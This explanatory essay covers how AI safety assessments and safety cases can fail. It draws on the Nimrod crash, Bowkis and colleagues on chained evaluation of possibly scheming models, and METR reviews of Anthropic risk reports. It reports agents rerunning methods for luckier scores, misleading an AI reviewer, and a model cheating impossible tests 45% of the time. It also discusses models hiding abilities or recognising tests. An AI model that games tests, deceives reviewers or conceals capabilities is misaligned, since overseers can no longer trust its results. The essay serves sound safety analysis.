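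Novelty did not reliably predict results either. In two extra runs, the researchers accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel enough. In the audits, the winning method did much better than the usual winner on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent ran the same method again, hoping for a luckier score. In eight, it tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved proposals. One agent planned to copy the form of a benchmark's questions, which the rules prohibited, but vary the wording enough to defend this as "a generic pressure pattern". None of the eight reached the top three for its fault, and no cheating attempt became a reported result. The researchers note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

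In a more ambitious test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting all ten faults in an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt scored 65% on the audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the agent was optimising for the audit, so a good score is weaker evidence here than in the main experiment.

Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to faults that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and warn that these tests measure a model's behaviour in use only indirectly. Someone still has to combine the results into a judgement about whether the model is safe to release. Engineers in other industries have written such judgements for decades.

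### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate. In his 2009 review, he concluded that fuel had most probably escaped during refuelling and ignited on a hot-air pipe, a danger that had been part of the design for decades.

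BAE Systems prepared a safety case for the Nimrod for the Ministry of Defence in the years before the accident, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that it was full of errors and missed the most important dangers. The people involved had assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for about thirty years, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise. He believed that competent work would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

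People who are already sure of the answer will write much the same document whether the aircraft is safe or dangerous. The document is therefore almost no evidence either way, just as ten convincing pages are almost no evidence for a plan if the agent that wrote them could do the same for any plan. The thirty years of flying were real evidence, but mainly about faults that cause frequent accidents. The RAF had also added in-flight refuelling in the 1980s, so the earlier flights were no evidence about the dangers it brought.

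Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. Engineers write a safety case to show that a system is safe, and people who set out to show something tend to look for evidence in its favour and explain away the rest. Leveson wanted engineers to look for ways the system could cause harm, and she pointed out that there was little research on whether safety cases make anything safer.

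Haddon-Cave drew a milder conclusion. He wanted to keep the documents, make them shorter and easier to understand, and rename them "risk cases" so that authors would think about what could go wrong.

### Recording the doubts

Defenders of safety cases accept that confirmation bias is a danger and have changed the method to counter it. In 2020 Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed a version called Assurance 2.0, in which a safety case's authors must look for defeaters, or reasons to doubt each claim. These authors keep every defeater in the document, along with their answer to it, for reviewers to see. They also ask how likely each piece of evidence would be if the claim were false, which is the comparison made in the likelihood ratio.

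This would have improved the Nimrod safety case, but a list of doubts gives little protection unless someone has to resolve them before anyone can approve the system. BAE Systems had recorded many doubts. When it handed over its work, more than 40% of the hazards it had identified were still marked as open and more than 30% as unclassified. Haddon-Cave found that the company had not made the scale of this clear to the ministry, which accepted the work as finished.

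Authors who choose their own defeaters can, even unintentionally, choose the ones they can answer. The agent that proposed the cheaper safety test answered several objections but left out the most important one. If a separate team looked for defeaters and was rewarded for each serious one it found, the head of safety would get some of the benefit of a debate. Leveson's objection is strongest against safety cases where only the authors look for problems.

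### How honest research could add up to a false assurance

AI agents may eventually do the research behind a safety case as well as write it. Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which one generation of agents helps researchers judge whether the next is safe. Agents judged safe then help judge their own successors. Each round ends with an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming, which the paper calls an overall safety assessment. Even if the first agents are honest, they may wrongly clear a dishonest successor, which would then help judge the one after it.

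Bowkis and colleagues base their argument on a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have a clear test of success. Fuzzy tasks lack such a test, although people may still do them reliably. For example, nobody can give an exact rule for recognising a bus in a photograph, but people rarely get it wrong. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks where human judgement is flawed in a consistent direction, which they call hard to supervise. For example, researchers may study a small model that they deliberately trained to deceive, and then have to judge how far the results apply to a much larger model that nobody trained to deceive.

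The argument works only if the errors are consistent, because a company could reduce random errors by asking more reviewers. The category overlaps with what Carlsmith calls conceptual research.

AI could make the problem worse without any intention to deceive. Agents produce research much faster than people can review it, so reviewers will be under pressure to hurry. Some of the agents' arguments may use concepts that people don't have. Current models also make errors that look like success. Given impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. Bowkis and colleagues think people can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but expect this to change as agents take on work that is harder to check.

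The research could also be free of errors and still lead to the wrong conclusion. One example is a set of ten papers, each with some evidence that the next model is not scheming. All ten assume the "persona selection model", the theory that a chatbot's behaviour comes from a character that training picked out from the many it had learned to imitate. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers may be misleading.

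Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the head of safety begins by thinking that there is a 20% chance that the model is scheming. If it isn't, every paper will be reassuring. If it is, each paper has an even chance of exposing it, but only if the theory is correct. If the theory is wrong, every paper will be reassuring whatever the model is doing. Say there is a one in ten chance that it is wrong. If the model is scheming, the probability that all ten papers are reassuring is then:

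0.9 × (½)¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.10

Ten reassuring papers therefore favour an honest model by about 10 to 1. Suppose instead that each paper rests on a different theory, and that each theory has an independent one in ten chance of being wrong. A scheming model would pass any one paper with probability 0.9 × ½ + 0.1 = 0.55, and all ten with probability 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.0025. The ten papers would then favour an honest model by about 400 to 1.

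| Reassuring papers | Chance the model is scheming (separate theories) | Chance the model is scheming (one shared theory) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 3 | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.06% | 2.5% |
| 100 | almost zero | 2.4% |

A single paper is equally strong evidence in both columns, so a reviewer could not find the difference by reading the papers one at a time. When the papers share a theory, another 90 add almost nothing. However many the agents write, their combined weight can never exceed 10 to 1, because the theory has a one in ten chance of being wrong. To get beyond the 40 to 1 that the decision about the cheaper test required, the head of safety would need to be more than 97.5% sure of the theory, and more papers based on it would not increase that confidence.

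In real research, nobody has a list of the shared assumptions. Papers can share an author model, the reviewers' habits of thought or a method of measurement. Every pair of papers can also be independent even though the whole group is not. For example, if someone flips two coins and notes whether they match, any two of the three facts (the first result, the second result and whether they match) are independent, but together they determine the third. The connections can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every paper that had assumed this was impossible could fail at once.

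A company could ask an agent to pick out a few decisive papers, which would leave fewer connections to trace. But it would then have to trust the agent's choice, which brings back the problem of filtered evidence. Bowkis and colleagues think safety engineering may help here. They mention Bloomfield and Rushby's method, which uses diagrams of probabilities to map how pieces of evidence depend on one another, though these diagrams can include only the connections that someone has noticed.

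Another approach is to train agents on similar tasks with known answers. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it could then design good new ones. But if the existing tests measure honesty poorly, the agent will learn their faults. To find out how serious these problems are, Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use AI to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, also using AI, tries to find them. They also suggest using finished research that the AI did not see in training, because researchers already know how it turned out.

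Their paper explains how an honest research programme could fail, but does not estimate how likely that is. They acknowledge that human research has the same weaknesses. Science has usually overcome them by trial and error. Shah hopes this will work for safety research too, but Bowkis and colleagues fear it would come too late.

### Outside reviews of a real assessment

AI companies already publish documents of this kind, though people still do much of the work. In August 2026 Anthropic released a report on the risks from its models, including Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February.

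Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this rating with eight claims. The third is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects all their behaviour. Four arguments support this claim, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, how Anthropic trained these models, and an assessment of the models themselves. From each argument alone, the report concludes only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

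These arguments may overlap, like the ten papers. The first and the last probably depend in part on similar tests, so a model that could hide its aims from those tests would weaken both. The report lists one related limitation, that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but a model from the same family may well share the blind spots of the models under review.

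METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, published a review of this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

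The reviewers accepted the conclusion but found much of the argument for it too weak. Their doubt about the methods is the more important criticism. If Anthropic would probably have written a similar report about more dangerous models, the report is weak evidence that these models are safe, even if every statement in it is true.

The reviewers read Anthropic's internal version, which includes examples that the public version leaves out. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who had read only the public version would have been too optimistic. Companies can have good reasons to withhold such details, but doing so affects readers in the same way as any other selection of evidence.

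Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on the internal report and did not investigate the models or the monitoring directly. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither. Its feedback led only to minor changes that did not alter the conclusions.

A year earlier, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had similarly agreed that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed little risk of sabotage, partly because of what those models could not do. This kind of argument has the advantage that a model's abilities are easier to measure than its goals. It fails if the model hides some of its abilities, a limitation Anthropic also lists. It also gets weaker as models become more capable, and at some point a company will have to rely on evidence about alignment instead.

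METR has been more critical of Anthropic's assessments of a different risk, that AI could speed up AI research dangerously. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR judged that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was that the report relied on a survey, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. The report also left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

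METR had access to a private version of the August report and to extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for this risk.

Events showed whether the assessments of the research ideas were right, but they will not soon do the same for these assessments. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe in a given period is 1% if Anthropic is right and 10% if it is badly mistaken. The chance of a period without a catastrophe is then 99% if Anthropic is right and 90% if it is badly mistaken, which is only 1.1 times as high. Smaller predictions would be easier to check. For example, before using a new model, a company could write down what share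 of deliberately planted misbehaviour it expects its monitoring to catch, and later compare that figure with the result.
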